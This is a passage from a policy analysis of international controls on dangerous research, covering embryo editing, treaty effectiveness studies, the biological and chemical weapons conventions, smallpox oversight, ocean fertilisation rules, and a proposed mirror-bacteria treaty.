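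Some of those countries passed their laws before the convention. Germany outlawed heritable changes in its Embryo Protection Act of 1990, seven years earlier. The convention may have encouraged later laws, including some outside Europe, or it may have recorded a view that most governments already held. A survey taken at one moment cannot show which is true. Knowing when each country passed its law and whether the convention came up in the debate would help.

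The only known violation of the norm took place in China, which is not a party to the convention. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines from 2003 already forbade the procedure but carried no criminal penalty. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting an edited embryo a specific crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years.

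A single case in a country that had not joined the convention is not enough to show that the convention works. Few scientists are able and willing to try such a thing, and most countries are not parties, so the first case might well have occurred outside the convention by chance. A secret attempt in a member country could also have gone unnoticed. It is also unclear whether membership would have stopped He, who kept the pregnancies secret. China adopted a criminal penalty because of the scandal, without the convention's influence. The convention's requirement of appropriate sanctions might have led China to adopt one sooner, and that might have deterred him.

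Commercial interest has grown since. In 2025 at least three American start-ups, Preventive, Manhattan Genomics and Bootstrap Bio, were working on editing human embryos. Preventive raised about $30 million and said it would not attempt a pregnancy unless its research showed the technique was safe. Since late 2015 the United States Congress has barred the country's drug regulator from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Preventive had considered working in other countries, including the United Arab Emirates.

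The companies' interest in other countries shows that restrictions influence where people plan to do this work, but the restriction here was an American budget provision. The companies might have avoided Europe even without the convention, since many European countries have their own bans.

### What 224 studies of treaties found

The widest survey of the evidence is a 2022 synthesis by Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They collected 224 statistical studies of treaties between more than two countries and combined the results of the 82 better ones in a meta-analysis. Poirier answered "Not really" when Nautilus asked him whether treaties work (*Do International Treaties Work?*).

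Trade and finance treaties were the exception and generally achieved what their members intended. The researchers found no measurable benefit from treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs or security. A few treaties were associated with harm. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the worst results were for the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which studies linked to an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign human-rights treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

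Outside trade and finance, enforcement, meaning penalties such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design feature the researchers examined that was associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties outside trade and finance are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

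Outside trade and finance, that advice rests on only two treaties, both environmental. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* reports that two of the five environmental treaties in the analysis had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime affairs and security did. Those two may have done better for other reasons. Negotiators tend to agree on penalties when the problem is already manageable, as it was with the ozone layer. Of the 20 trade and finance treaties, 11 had no enforcement mechanism, although that group did well overall.

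Another difficulty is the common scale the researchers used to compare studies of subjects as different as tariffs and torture. They converted each result into a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error, a measure of the estimate's uncertainty. A 7 per cent cut in emissions with a standard error of 2 points scores 3.5, but the same cut with a standard error of 7 points scores only 1. A higher score can therefore reflect a more precise estimate or a larger effect. Trade economists can often use records for thousands of pairs of countries over decades, whereas a study of Kyoto has a few dozen countries at most, so some of the advantage of trade treaties may reflect better data.

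The synthesis also found larger effects when studies measured them from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating and signing may influence governments more than the legal obligations that follow. Their suggestion is consistent with the CTBT, which has never been in force, but a simpler possible explanation for the larger effects is that governments sign once they have already decided to change.

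Better methods can also reverse the verdict on a treaty. According to Down To Earth, the synthesis ranks a 1988 European protocol on nitrogen oxides, which cause smog and acid rain, among the less successful agreements, along with Kyoto. Isaksen (2018), in *Have international pollution protocols made a difference?*, compared each country that ratified the protocol with an artificial twin and found emissions 18 per cent lower after ten years. For two related protocols, on sulphur dioxide and on the vapours given off by fuels and solvents, the reductions were 22 and 20 per cent. Earlier studies had found no effect from the sulphur protocol. Some of the pollution may have moved to other countries through trade, as with Kyoto. But these effects are larger than most researchers have found for Kyoto, and the protocols had no comparable penalties.

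## Existing international controls on dangerous laboratory work and experiments

The ethics review that the Oviedo Convention requires protects study participants, but does little for outsiders who might catch a virus that escapes from the laboratory. Other international rules address danger to outsiders from biological agents, toxic chemicals, the smallpox virus and experiments in the ocean. Each must leave room for useful research that can look much like dangerous work.

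### Germs: a ban on purposes

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in 1972, entered into force in 1975 and now has nearly 190 parties. Article I bans the development, production and possession of biological agents and toxins of types and in quantities that have "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It does not list specific agents. A laboratory may therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to make a weapon. Article I does not mention research, so studying how a germ spreads is lawful unless it amounts to developing a weapon. The convention does not define where such development begins.

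The purpose of biological research is hard to judge from outside. In September 2001 *The New York Times* reported that American agencies had secretly built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment, and planned to make a strain of anthrax that might defeat the vaccine. Officials considered this work defensive because they wanted to know what an enemy could do, but they would probably have viewed the same projects in Iran differently.

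The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors to check whether members comply. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted the leak only in 1992.

A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia filed such a complaint in October 2022, accusing the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation. The parties have also agreed to exchange yearly reports on their defence programmes and high-containment laboratories, but only about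 half usually send one, and nobody checks the contents.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Negotiators began work on a verification protocol in 1995. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. It would have required governments to declare their defence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some vaccine plants. A new organisation would have made routine visits to declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

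The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001. It argued that inspections would not catch a determined violator but would expose the secrets of American defence laboratories and drug companies. It also said that redrafting would not help because the whole approach was flawed.

Events in Iraq gave this argument some support. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors there had far greater powers than the draft protocol offered, yet they took four years to get the government to admit that it had made germ weapons. But they got the admission partly by checking records, which showed that Iraq had imported nearly 40 tonnes of medium for growing bacteria, vastly more than its hospitals needed. Routine declarations and visits might have turned up similar discrepancies in other countries, and would at least have made a secret programme riskier to run.

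The protocol might have failed even with American support. China, Iran, Pakistan and several other countries had their own objections, partly over export controls, and the American refusal meant they never had to decide whether to accept it. In December 2001 the United States proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the parties suspended their review conference for a year. Verification then stayed off the formal agenda for two decades.

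### The talks in 2026

The parties returned to the subject in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures", according to the UN's *The eighth session of the Working Group* (2026). The group works by consensus and has moved slowly. It failed to adopt a final report in December 2025, according to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), and needed three more sessions in 2026.

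Richard Guthrie, who follows the talks from Geneva, reports in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that officials had marked 93.5 per cent of the draft report green (agreed) or yellow by the end of August. The remaining disputes included trade restrictions, which some developing countries see as a breach of the convention's promise to share biology for peaceful purposes. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding".

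The last session opened on 7 December 2026 and was due to end four days later. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates that the convention still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026).

An agreement would not change that immediately. The draft provides for one mechanism to review new science and another to promote cooperation, but on verification it mainly sets out what governments might discuss next. If the talks fail, Guthrie doubts that many governments would pay for another four years of them after the 2027 review conference. Some delegates have privately suggested working instead through the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. That might lead to better investigations of alleged attacks, but not to inspections of secret laboratories.

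### Chemicals: quantities and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, also defines banned weapons by their purpose. Its permitted purposes include research, medicine, farming and protection against chemical weapons, according to the text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Unlike the BWC, it has lists of chemicals and an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

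The strictest list, Schedule 1, contains chemicals with little use except as weapons, such as the nerve agents sarin and VX. A country may hold no more than 1 tonne of them in total and acquire no more than 1 tonne in a year. Smaller limits apply to individual sites, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*.

| Site | Permitted purpose | Limit | Declared to the OPCW and inspected? |
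|---|---|---|---|
| One small-scale facility per country | Any permitted purpose for Schedule 1 | The national limit of 1 tonne | Yes |
| One further facility | Protection | 10 kg a year | Yes |
| Other approved facilities | Research, medicine or drugs | 10 kg a year each | Yes |
| Ordinary laboratories | Research, medicine or drugs | Less than 100 g a year each | No |

Under the CWC, a government does not have to declare a university laboratory that makes 50 grams a year of nitrogen mustard, a Schedule 1 chemical that doctors have used against cancer since the 1940s. For the laboratory to make 150 grams a year, the government must approve the site and send the OPCW its location and a technical description at least 180 days before work begins. The government must also agree inspection procedures with the OPCW. It then reports every year on what the laboratory made, used, stored and passed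 on, and what the laboratory expects to make in the coming year.

Any declared Schedule 1 production facility is open to inspection, according to UK government guidance (2016). At the chemist's laboratory, inspectors would check that she was making only the declared chemical, that the quantities fitted her stated purpose and that none had gone missing. The frequency of visits depends on the risk, including the quantities and the kind of work, and the treaty sets no fixed number. At the main small-scale facility, no reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres and the production lines may not run continuously, which makes it hard to convert the site quickly into a weapons factory.

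The 100-gram exemption is generous. About 10 milligrams of VX on the skin can kill an adult, so 100 grams is in theory 10,000 lethal doses, though no attacker could spread it that efficiently. The exemption does not cover protective research, so a defence laboratory that makes even a gram of nerve agent to test gas masks must do so at a declared site. This rule is sensible because defence work most resembles weapons development.

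Inspectors can also go to undeclared sites if one party accuses another. These "challenge inspections" go ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote against them within 12 hours. They are much easier to obtain than CTBT inspections, which need 30 of 51 votes in favour. Yet no party has requested a challenge inspection, perhaps because governments fear embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, or retaliatory inspections of their own sites.

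### Smallpox: one virus in two laboratories

After vaccination wiped out smallpox in the late 1970s, governments gathered the known samples of variola, the virus that causes it. Only two laboratories may now keep the live virus, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state institute near Novosibirsk.

The World Health Organization (WHO) oversees all research with live variola virus, which causes smallpox, through an advisory committee it set up in 1999, as described in WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*. The research must benefit public health, and WHO's member states are supposed to have access to any resulting vaccines, drugs and tests, according to the *Summary report of the 24th and 25th meetings* (2024).

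A scientist with a possible new smallpox treatment first tests it on related viruses, such as the one that causes mpox. If the results are good, the CDC or VECTOR can propose a test on variola. According to *Report on work with live variola virus*, a presentation by Hutson, the head of the CDC's poxvirus branch, the committee looks for convincing results from the related viruses, in animals where relevant, and a reason why the test requires live variola. A request from the American drug regulator can help to supply that reason. The committee votes every year on all such work, including projects already under way. Around the start of 2024, the CDC had eight approved projects: three on treatments, two on vaccines, two on diagnostic tests and one on infecting mice.

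Hutson gives some evidence that substitutes are not always good enough. One diagnostic device detected the virus's DNA but missed the whole virus until the researchers added another liquid. Several antibodies attached to virus killed by radiation but not to live virus. These results are specific enough to take seriously, even though the CDC has an interest in keeping its samples.

The rules also apply to laboratories that have never held the virus. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported a committee proposal to let them work with fragments of up to 20 per cent of the virus's genome, and WHO later made this the upper limit. Scientists may not put variola genes into related viruses, since this might produce something more dangerous. WHO asks governments to write its rules on variola DNA into their own biosafety regulations. It has reason to worry about synthesis, because in 2018 Canadian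 researchers described building horsepox, a related virus, from DNA they had ordered by mail.

WHO is supposed to inspect both laboratories every two years, with help from independent experts. Inspectors who visited Atlanta in spring 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction but asked for a plan of improvements, according to WHO (2026). The schedule has slipped at times, and WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. The pandemic probably explains most of that gap, but a gas explosion damaged a VECTOR building during it, in September 2019, and outsiders had to rely on Russia's assurance that the affected area held no dangerous material.

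The World Health Organization's (WHO's) oversight of smallpox research rests on resolutions of its governing body, the World Health Assembly, rather than on a treaty. Under WHO's constitution, these resolutions are recommendations. WHO cannot enter a laboratory without the country's consent or punish a country that runs an unapproved experiment. The arrangement works because the United States and Russia accept it, and each has a reason to want inspectors in the other's laboratory. The American government announced in January 2026 that it had left WHO, yet it let WHO's team into the Atlanta laboratory three months later.

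International cooperation cannot secure samples that nobody knows about. In July 2014 a worker clearing a storeroom near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, and tests showed that the virus in two of them could still grow. The official smallpox storage sites had passed inspections for years, but inspectors can only check stocks at the places they visit.

WHO originally intended the arrangement for storing smallpox virus to be temporary, but the World Health Assembly has repeatedly put off destroying the virus. In 2024 it endorsed keeping the virus for further research, and it plans to review the question in 2029 or sooner.

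### Ocean experiments: a permit that few governments have accepted

In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water has little iron. Fertilising the water with iron can set off a bloom that takes up carbon dioxide, but it may also disrupt food webs or use up oxygen. The London Protocol of 1996, which regulates dumping at sea, did not mention such experiments. Its parties resolved in 2008 that only legitimate scientific research on ocean fertilisation should go ahead, and in 2010 they adopted guidelines for assessing such research. Neither decision was legally binding. In 2012 a private project put about 100 tonnes of iron sulphate into the Pacific off western Canada, hoping to revive salmon stocks and sell carbon credits.

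The parties responded in October 2013 with an amendment on marine geoengineering, meaning deliberate large-scale interventions in the ocean. An oceanographer who wanted to fertilise a patch of sea would have to apply to her government for a permit. She would submit a risk assessment and show that the project was real research, and the permit would require her to monitor and report the effects. Her government would supervise the work, without international inspectors.

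Under the wording quoted in Columbia Law School's *International Governance of mCDR* (2025), the amendment controls a technique only once the parties list it. So far they have listed only ocean fertilisation. A company that wanted to add alkaline minerals to seawater, another way to absorb carbon dioxide, would not need a permit under the amendment, though the protocol's older dumping rules might still apply. Some official descriptions make the amendment sound broader. *Marine geoengineering*, from IMO, the UN shipping agency that hosts the treaty, describes a general prohibition with a "positive list" of methods proven safe.

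The parties are considering rules for other techniques, including alkaline minerals and sinking seaweed. In 2023 they said that such activities should be deferred unless they are legitimate research. They are also debating a condition that nobody should profit directly from an experiment, according to IMO's *Statement on Marine Geoengineering*. A strict reading could exclude start-ups that pay for trials by selling carbon credits. This would remove a motive for exaggerating results, but might also leave some useful experiments without funding.

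None of this is binding yet. Amendments to the protocol take effect 60 days after two thirds of the parties accept them, and then only for the countries that have accepted, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol*. The protocol has a little over 50 parties, so the amendment needs roughly 36 acceptances. Britain was the first to accept, in 2016, and nine countries had done so by 2025. At that rate of about one a year, the amendment would enter into force in the early 2050s. The United States, home to several companies in this field, has not ratified the protocol.

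### Control by purpose and control by list

| | What triggers control | Who approves the work | Who inspects | What remains free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | A hostile purpose | No international body | No international body | All peaceful and defensive research |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | A hostile purpose, or work with a listed chemical | The national government | The OPCW | Making under 100 g a year for research or medicine, without declaration |
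| Smallpox arrangement | Use of live virus, or of too much of its DNA | WHO, on its committee's advice | WHO | Most work on related viruses and short DNA fragments |
| London Protocol amendment (not in force) | A listed technique | The national government | The national government | Techniques not on the list |

A ban on purposes does not go out of date, but inspectors need a list of specific chemicals to check. The Novichok nerve agents illustrate both points. A Soviet chemist revealed their existence in the early 1990s, but the parties to the CWC left them off the list. When attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, they still broke the convention, which forbids using any poison as a weapon. Until 2019, however, a laboratory could have made the same substance for research without declaring it. That year the parties added three families of chemicals and one single chemical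 to Schedule 1, the first change to the lists since the treaty began, according to the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Facilities making these chemicals then came under the existing rules on declarations, more than 25 years after the agents became publicly known.

Quantity limits work for chemicals because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent and a researcher needs grams. They work much less well for living organisms, because a few bacteria can grow into a large batch within days. An inspector who finds only one small tube therefore learns little about what the laboratory could produce within a month. This is one reason nobody could simply copy the CWC's thresholds into the BWC.

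International inspection of dangerous laboratory work is uneven. Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both the Chemical and Biological Weapons Conventions because it is a chemical made by a living thing. A laboratory that makes 200 grams of it a year must accept inspections by the OPCW, but no international body inspects laboratories that grow plague bacteria, which can spread from person to person.

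Only the chemical and smallpox rules now both permit research and subject it to outside checks, and they burden laboratories in different ways. For chemists, the burden is mostly paperwork. The Australian Government (1994) applies the CWC through a statute that requires permits, permit renewals and record-keeping, and provides for visits from national inspectors. A small start-up might find this burdensome, but the 100-gram exemption spares most university research from international reporting, and fewer than about 40 sites worldwide usually declare Schedule 1 production.

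Smallpox researchers give up more, because nearly all of them must rely on another laboratory. BioFactura, an American company developing an antibody treatment, cannot do its own tests on the live virus. Hutson describes how the antibodies go to the CDC for testing as they move through the stages of production, since changes in manufacturing could weaken their effect. This dependence is tolerable for a disease that no longer infects anyone, but it would be a much heavier burden for influenza, which thousands of scientists study and which changes every year.

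## What would carry over to dangerous biological research

The questions that separated the Oviedo Convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the CTBT have different answers for research on enhanced influenza viruses and research on mirror-image bacteria. Influenza researchers sometimes deliberately make a virus more dangerous to learn which natural mutations to watch for. Mirror-image bacteria do not exist yet, and some of the scientists best placed to make them have asked that no one do so.

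| | Enhanced pathogens | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Can a rule define the forbidden act? | Only by its likely result | Yes for a living cell, less clearly for the steps towards one |
| Can outsiders see it? | No | No, though it needs unusual materials |
| One act or accumulation? | One escape could be enough | One organism could be enough |
| How many can do it? | Many laboratories | Nobody yet, and at first only well-funded groups |

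### Enhanced pathogens: a funding ban with a review attached

The United States Government (2026) decided in July to stop funding what it calls "dangerous gain-of-function" research, where gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger ability. Research falls under this label if it meets two conditions. First, it must seek, achieve or carry a substantial risk of one of seven results, such as a germ that spreads more easily, infects new species, resists drugs or defeats a vaccine. Second, it must be capable of doing serious harm to society, for example by causing so many hospital admissions that the health system stops working properly.

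A scientist whose project might fit the definition can still apply for funding. Her institution's review committee, which must have at least five members, helps her assess the risks and change the experiment so that it does not produce a forbidden result. A national panel of officials and experts then advises the funding agency, within 90 days if possible. The panel is supposed to confirm that the project falls outside the ban. However, under a footnote, reviewers should also weigh possible medical benefits against the harm, so it is unclear whether a large enough benefit could take an experiment out of the definition.

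If an experiment unexpectedly produces a forbidden result, the researcher must stop and report it within 24 hours. If she fails to recognise and report it, she and her institution can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work, and extending it would require a new law, but institutions that take federal money must report such work every year.

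Earlier American rules relied on lists, which can go out of date. The new definition avoids that problem because it can apply to any pathogen, but it is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks the policy could be too loose or too strict, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu. Of 40 projects the government paused in 2025, about half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology objects that the ban will weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. The society represents scientists who stand to lose grants, but the tuberculosis projects suggest that its objection has some merit.

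Regulators applying the Oviedo Convention have to judge what a scientist intends, while American reviewers have to predict what an experiment will produce. Predicting results is arguably harder, because the scientist may not know them in advance either.

### Mirror bacteria: a call for a halt

In December 2024, 38 scientists working in nine countries published a warning about mirror organisms. *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues) urged that nobody create them, even with built-in safeguards, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), several scientists who now oppose making mirror bacteria had once pursued that goal. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety examined the analysis and supported its key findings.

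UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee has recommended a precautionary global moratorium, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The World Health Organization does not itself call for a ban in its *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026), though it accepts that catastrophic harm is plausible, sees few benefits and quotes the scientists' appeal. The UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers favour something like a dedicated global forum to define "red lines" before mirror organisms become feasible, according to United Nations University.

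No government had outlawed the creation of mirror organisms by September 2026, Huxiu reports, although the American funding ban covers it. Britain's main research funder has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that others might misuse.

Governments probably have time to act before anyone can make a mirror organism. WHO expects that to be at least a decade away. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026), written for the research organisation RAND, gives a range of ten to 30 years. No known group is now trying to make one, according to BBC Science Focus, although the European Union, the United States and China have all funded such projects, some as recently as 2019.

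The danger is still partly conjecture. The American National Academies note that significant evidence is missing and that opinions vary on how mirror cells would fare in nature, where they would have to compete with ordinary ones. Researchers can safely test parts of the question, for instance by exposing immune cells to mirror molecules. But a conclusive test would require a living mirror bacterium, which the scientists want to prevent anyone from creating.

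### Bans, reviews and caps

A complete ban suits an act that a treaty can specify and that few people want to defend. Making mirror bacteria nearly meets both conditions. Their main proposed use is to produce mirror-image molecules, which might make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. But WHO thinks chemists could probably make enough of these molecules without bacteria.

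A government can also join more easily when it has little to give up. In the earlier example of 100 countries, a country that lost 3.5 by giving up dangerous work would stop only if it put the chance of disaster above 7 per cent. If it lost only 0.1 by giving up mirror bacteria, that threshold would fall to 0.2 per cent, so even a government that doubts most of what the scientists say can have a reason to sign.

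Pathogen research has real benefits and many defenders, so prior review suits it better than a ban. The Oviedo Convention's protocol on research offers a procedure, but its reviewers weigh only the risks to participants. Reviewers of pathogen work would have to consider everyone the pathogen might infect. They could also ask, as the smallpox committee does, whether experiments on a safer related virus would give the same answer. A few experiments may be too dangerous for any benefit to justify, and governments could list and ban those in advance instead of asking a committee to refuse them one by one.

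Kyoto's caps have no useful equivalent for either kind of organism. A bacterium that divides every half hour can have more than a billion descendants after 15 hours, and no government could make up for an escape by buying units from another country. A cap could still apply to the ingredients of a mirror bacterium, before any organism exists.

### What could replace a distant signal

The CTBT's monitoring stations detect seismic waves and radioactive gas from nuclear tests, but virus research produces neither. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life, though such a test can find an organism only after someone has made it. Tracing a germ to its source, which Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) treat as a deterrent in *Deterrence by Resilience*, is also possible only after the germ exists. To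 prevent a dangerous experiment, inspectors need evidence from closer to the laboratory.

Orders for synthetic DNA are the most developed source. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require scientists with federal life-science grants to buy DNA only from certified suppliers, as explained in NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from an American organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats. A certified supplier must:

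- check every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, for sequences linked to dangerous germs and toxins
- verify who the customer is
- report suspicious orders
- keep records for at least eight years

New benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory will have to block any job that an approved screening program has not authorised, except during limited offline use. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

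This screening has several gaps. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), Kevin Esvelt of MIT points out that a buyer could split an order into short pieces among several suppliers. The rule exempts benchtop machines already in use, and scientists can alter a germ without ordering any DNA. The rule also doesn't cover private buyers. Bills in both houses of Congress would widen it, and the heads of the main AI companies have joined American DNA manufacturers in asking for a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). Manufacturers that already screen have an interest in making their competitors do the same.

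Screening could spread abroad without a treaty. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American standards to keep access to American customers. This would work like the ozone treaty's trade rules, except that the pressure would come from one large market instead of many treaty parties.

Screening DNA sequences would do little against mirror bacteria, because a mirror copy of a harmless gut bacterium could be dangerous due to its handedness even though its sequence looked harmless. Suppliers would have to watch for the mirror-image building blocks instead. In *Will mirror reagents or products be added to the Australia Group* (2025), the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked forecasters whether these materials would come under export controls by the end of 2032. The Australia Group is an informal group of governments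 that coordinates such controls for chemical and biological weapons.

Laboratory records can reveal work that involves no suspicious purchase. Under the American funding policy, the national panel may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their projects are not dangerous. A false statement therefore has at most a 25 per cent chance of being audited that year. If a laboratory made three, the chance that auditors would look at one or more of them would be up to 58 per cent (1 − 0.75³). Those are reasonable odds for deterring a careless scientist. But auditors must still recognise a false statement as false, and a secret laboratory does not file statements.

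Visits let inspectors compare the paperwork with freezers, notebooks and equipment. They work best at places inspectors already know about, so they depend on registration or a tip from someone inside.

Tips are most likely to come from colleagues, who may easily notice an experiment that outsiders cannot see. Wilson would require scientists to report one another's serious violations, as American lawyers must. Financial rewards could also encourage reporting. The American policies on pathogens and DNA orders both tie compliance to the False Claims Act, which lets private people sue on the government's behalf when it has been defrauded and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who reports a hidden experiment could therefore earn a reward in some cases. Reporting seems much less likely to work in a military laboratory, where informing foreigners about a colleague might count as treason.

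### Wilson's single treaty

Wilson would put bioengineering, nanotechnology and AI under one agreement based on a strong form of the precautionary principle, the idea that governments may act against a serious danger before scientists are certain of it. The UN climate convention only discourages governments from using uncertainty as an excuse for delay, but Wilson would require them to act once a body of experts found "reasonable grounds for concern". Supporters of the technology would then have to answer those concerns before continuing.

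The expert body would resemble a national regulator, with power to require permits, set safety rules and ban technologies. Its members would include scientists, lawyers, officials and representatives of the public, and it would invite comments before making major decisions unless they were urgent. The parties could overrule it by vote.

Laboratories doing sufficiently dangerous work would register, give notice of certain experiments and open their records to international inspectors. The most dangerous engineered germs would have to stay in the highest-containment laboratories, and each government would limit the number of dangerous laboratories to what its regulators could oversee. A government that regulated badly would pay for any significant damage that resulted. DNA synthesisers would need licences and electronic locators. Reviewers could make scientists remove sensitive details from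 a paper before publication, but could not make them withhold the whole paper.

Wilson's main argument for a single treaty is that the technologies overlap. An AI system might design an organism, and separate regulators for AI and biology might each leave the matter to the other. The American funding ban already has a similar gap, because it does not prohibit purely computational design of new organisms. A single treaty could also cover later dangers without a new negotiation, and it would put less strain on countries with few diplomats and little money.

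Some of these powers would be hard to use well. As an example of precaution, Wilson suggests restricting the synthesis of certain deadly viruses until experts can prove that a vaccine works. But scientists may need the virus to test the vaccine, as they sometimes do with smallpox. Reviewing papers also comes late, because by then the experiment is over and several people know how to repeat it. A review before funding could prevent the experiment.

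Wilson wants the parties to be able to bring a new technology under the treaty by a majority or two-thirds vote, and cites the Montreal Protocol as the model. But that protocol is stricter, since its parties must amend it to add a new group of chemicals. Few governments would let a majority of other countries restrict a technology that did not exist when they joined.

Separate treaties would also keep disputes over the hardest subject from delaying agreement on the easiest. A dispute over embryo research blocked the UN's proposed ban on cloned babies. A dispute over AI, where far more money and military power are at stake, could block a ban on mirror bacteria if one treaty covered both. A sensible compromise would be a short general convention with a protocol for each technology, modeled on the Oviedo Convention, as long as a state could join the mirror-bacteria protocol without waiting for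 the other protocols.

### Inspections and secrets

In 2001 the United States objected that inspections would expose commercial and defence secrets, and that objection is still strong for enhanced pathogens. A company's unfinished vaccine may be worth billions, and a defence laboratory's notes may show which germs a country cannot treat. Readers of an inspection report could also learn how to make the germ. The American funding policy handles this by keeping business and security secrets out of the review panel's public reports, but a government that trusts its own officials with such secrets may not trust foreign inspectors with them.

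The objection is weaker for mirror bacteria, because no company sells them and there is no known military programme to protect. Firms developing mirror-image drugs do have secrets, but inspectors would mainly need to know how long the molecules are and whether anything in the laboratory can reproduce. They could limit their instruments to checking those two things, much as the CTBT lets an inspected country limit a detector to certain radioactive substances.

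### Outline of a mirror-bacteria agreement

Several groups are already working on proposals. The Carnegie Endowment convenes an international group that is drafting recommendations, according to the Endowment's *Mirror Life Policy Working Group*. One of the group's four leaders heads a research institute in Shenzhen, though all four serve as individuals. NTI wants scientists to set the limits of research together with bodies such as WHO and the Biological Weapons Convention's support unit. The outline below combines such ideas with clauses from existing treaties, and its numbers are only illustrative.

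| Clause | Source | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No party may create a mirror organism that can reproduce, or let anyone under its control do so | The CTBT's ban on explosions and the 38 scientists' appeal | Partly mirrored cells are hard to classify |
| 2. Nobody may build a working mirror ribosome | A red line that some scientists propose, according to WHO | It also blocks a possible way to make drugs |
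| 3. Laboratories may make mirror DNA of up to 10,000 units freely, but must register to make longer pieces | The Chemical Weapons Convention's 100-gram exemption | Chemists can join short pieces |
| 4. An international committee approves each registered project and reviews it every year | The smallpox committee | Most people who understand the work have a stake in it |
| 5. Suppliers of mirror building blocks verify customers and keep records for eight years | The American policy on DNA orders | Skilled chemists can make their own |
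| 6. Inspectors may visit any suspected site unless three quarters of a council object | The Chemical Weapons Convention's challenge inspections | Governments may never dare to ask |
| 7. Scientists must report violations, and governments must protect those who do | Wilson, with protection added | It does little in a secret state programme |
| 8. Courts can stop work at once, and violators face a minimum prison sentence | Articles 23 and 25 of the Oviedo Convention, with the minimum added | A government is unlikely to prosecute itself |
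| 9. The treaty takes effect after 20 ratifications, including six of nine named countries | Kyoto's mixed conditions | Three capable countries could stay out |
| 10. Two thirds of the parties can tighten clauses 3 and 5, and they review the whole treaty every five years | The Montreal Protocol and Article 32 of the Oviedo Convention | A country may have to obey limits it opposed |
| 11. A party must give two years' notice to leave, and inspections continue until then | The Washington Naval Treaty, with inspections added | The notice may become too short |

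Clause 2 is likely to cause the most argument. A ribosome is the part of a cell that builds proteins. A mirror ribosome would build mirror proteins, which would be useful to drug makers, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to making a living mirror cell. If the treaty banned only the finished organism, a laboratory could lawfully prepare everything except the last step. The CTBT has the same weakness, because it does not ban preparations for a test. Banning mirror ribosomes would give up some possible benefits, but it would set a limit that inspectors could check well before anyone made a mirror bacterium. The National Academies suggest that mapping the technologies needed for mirror life may help governments find such limits.

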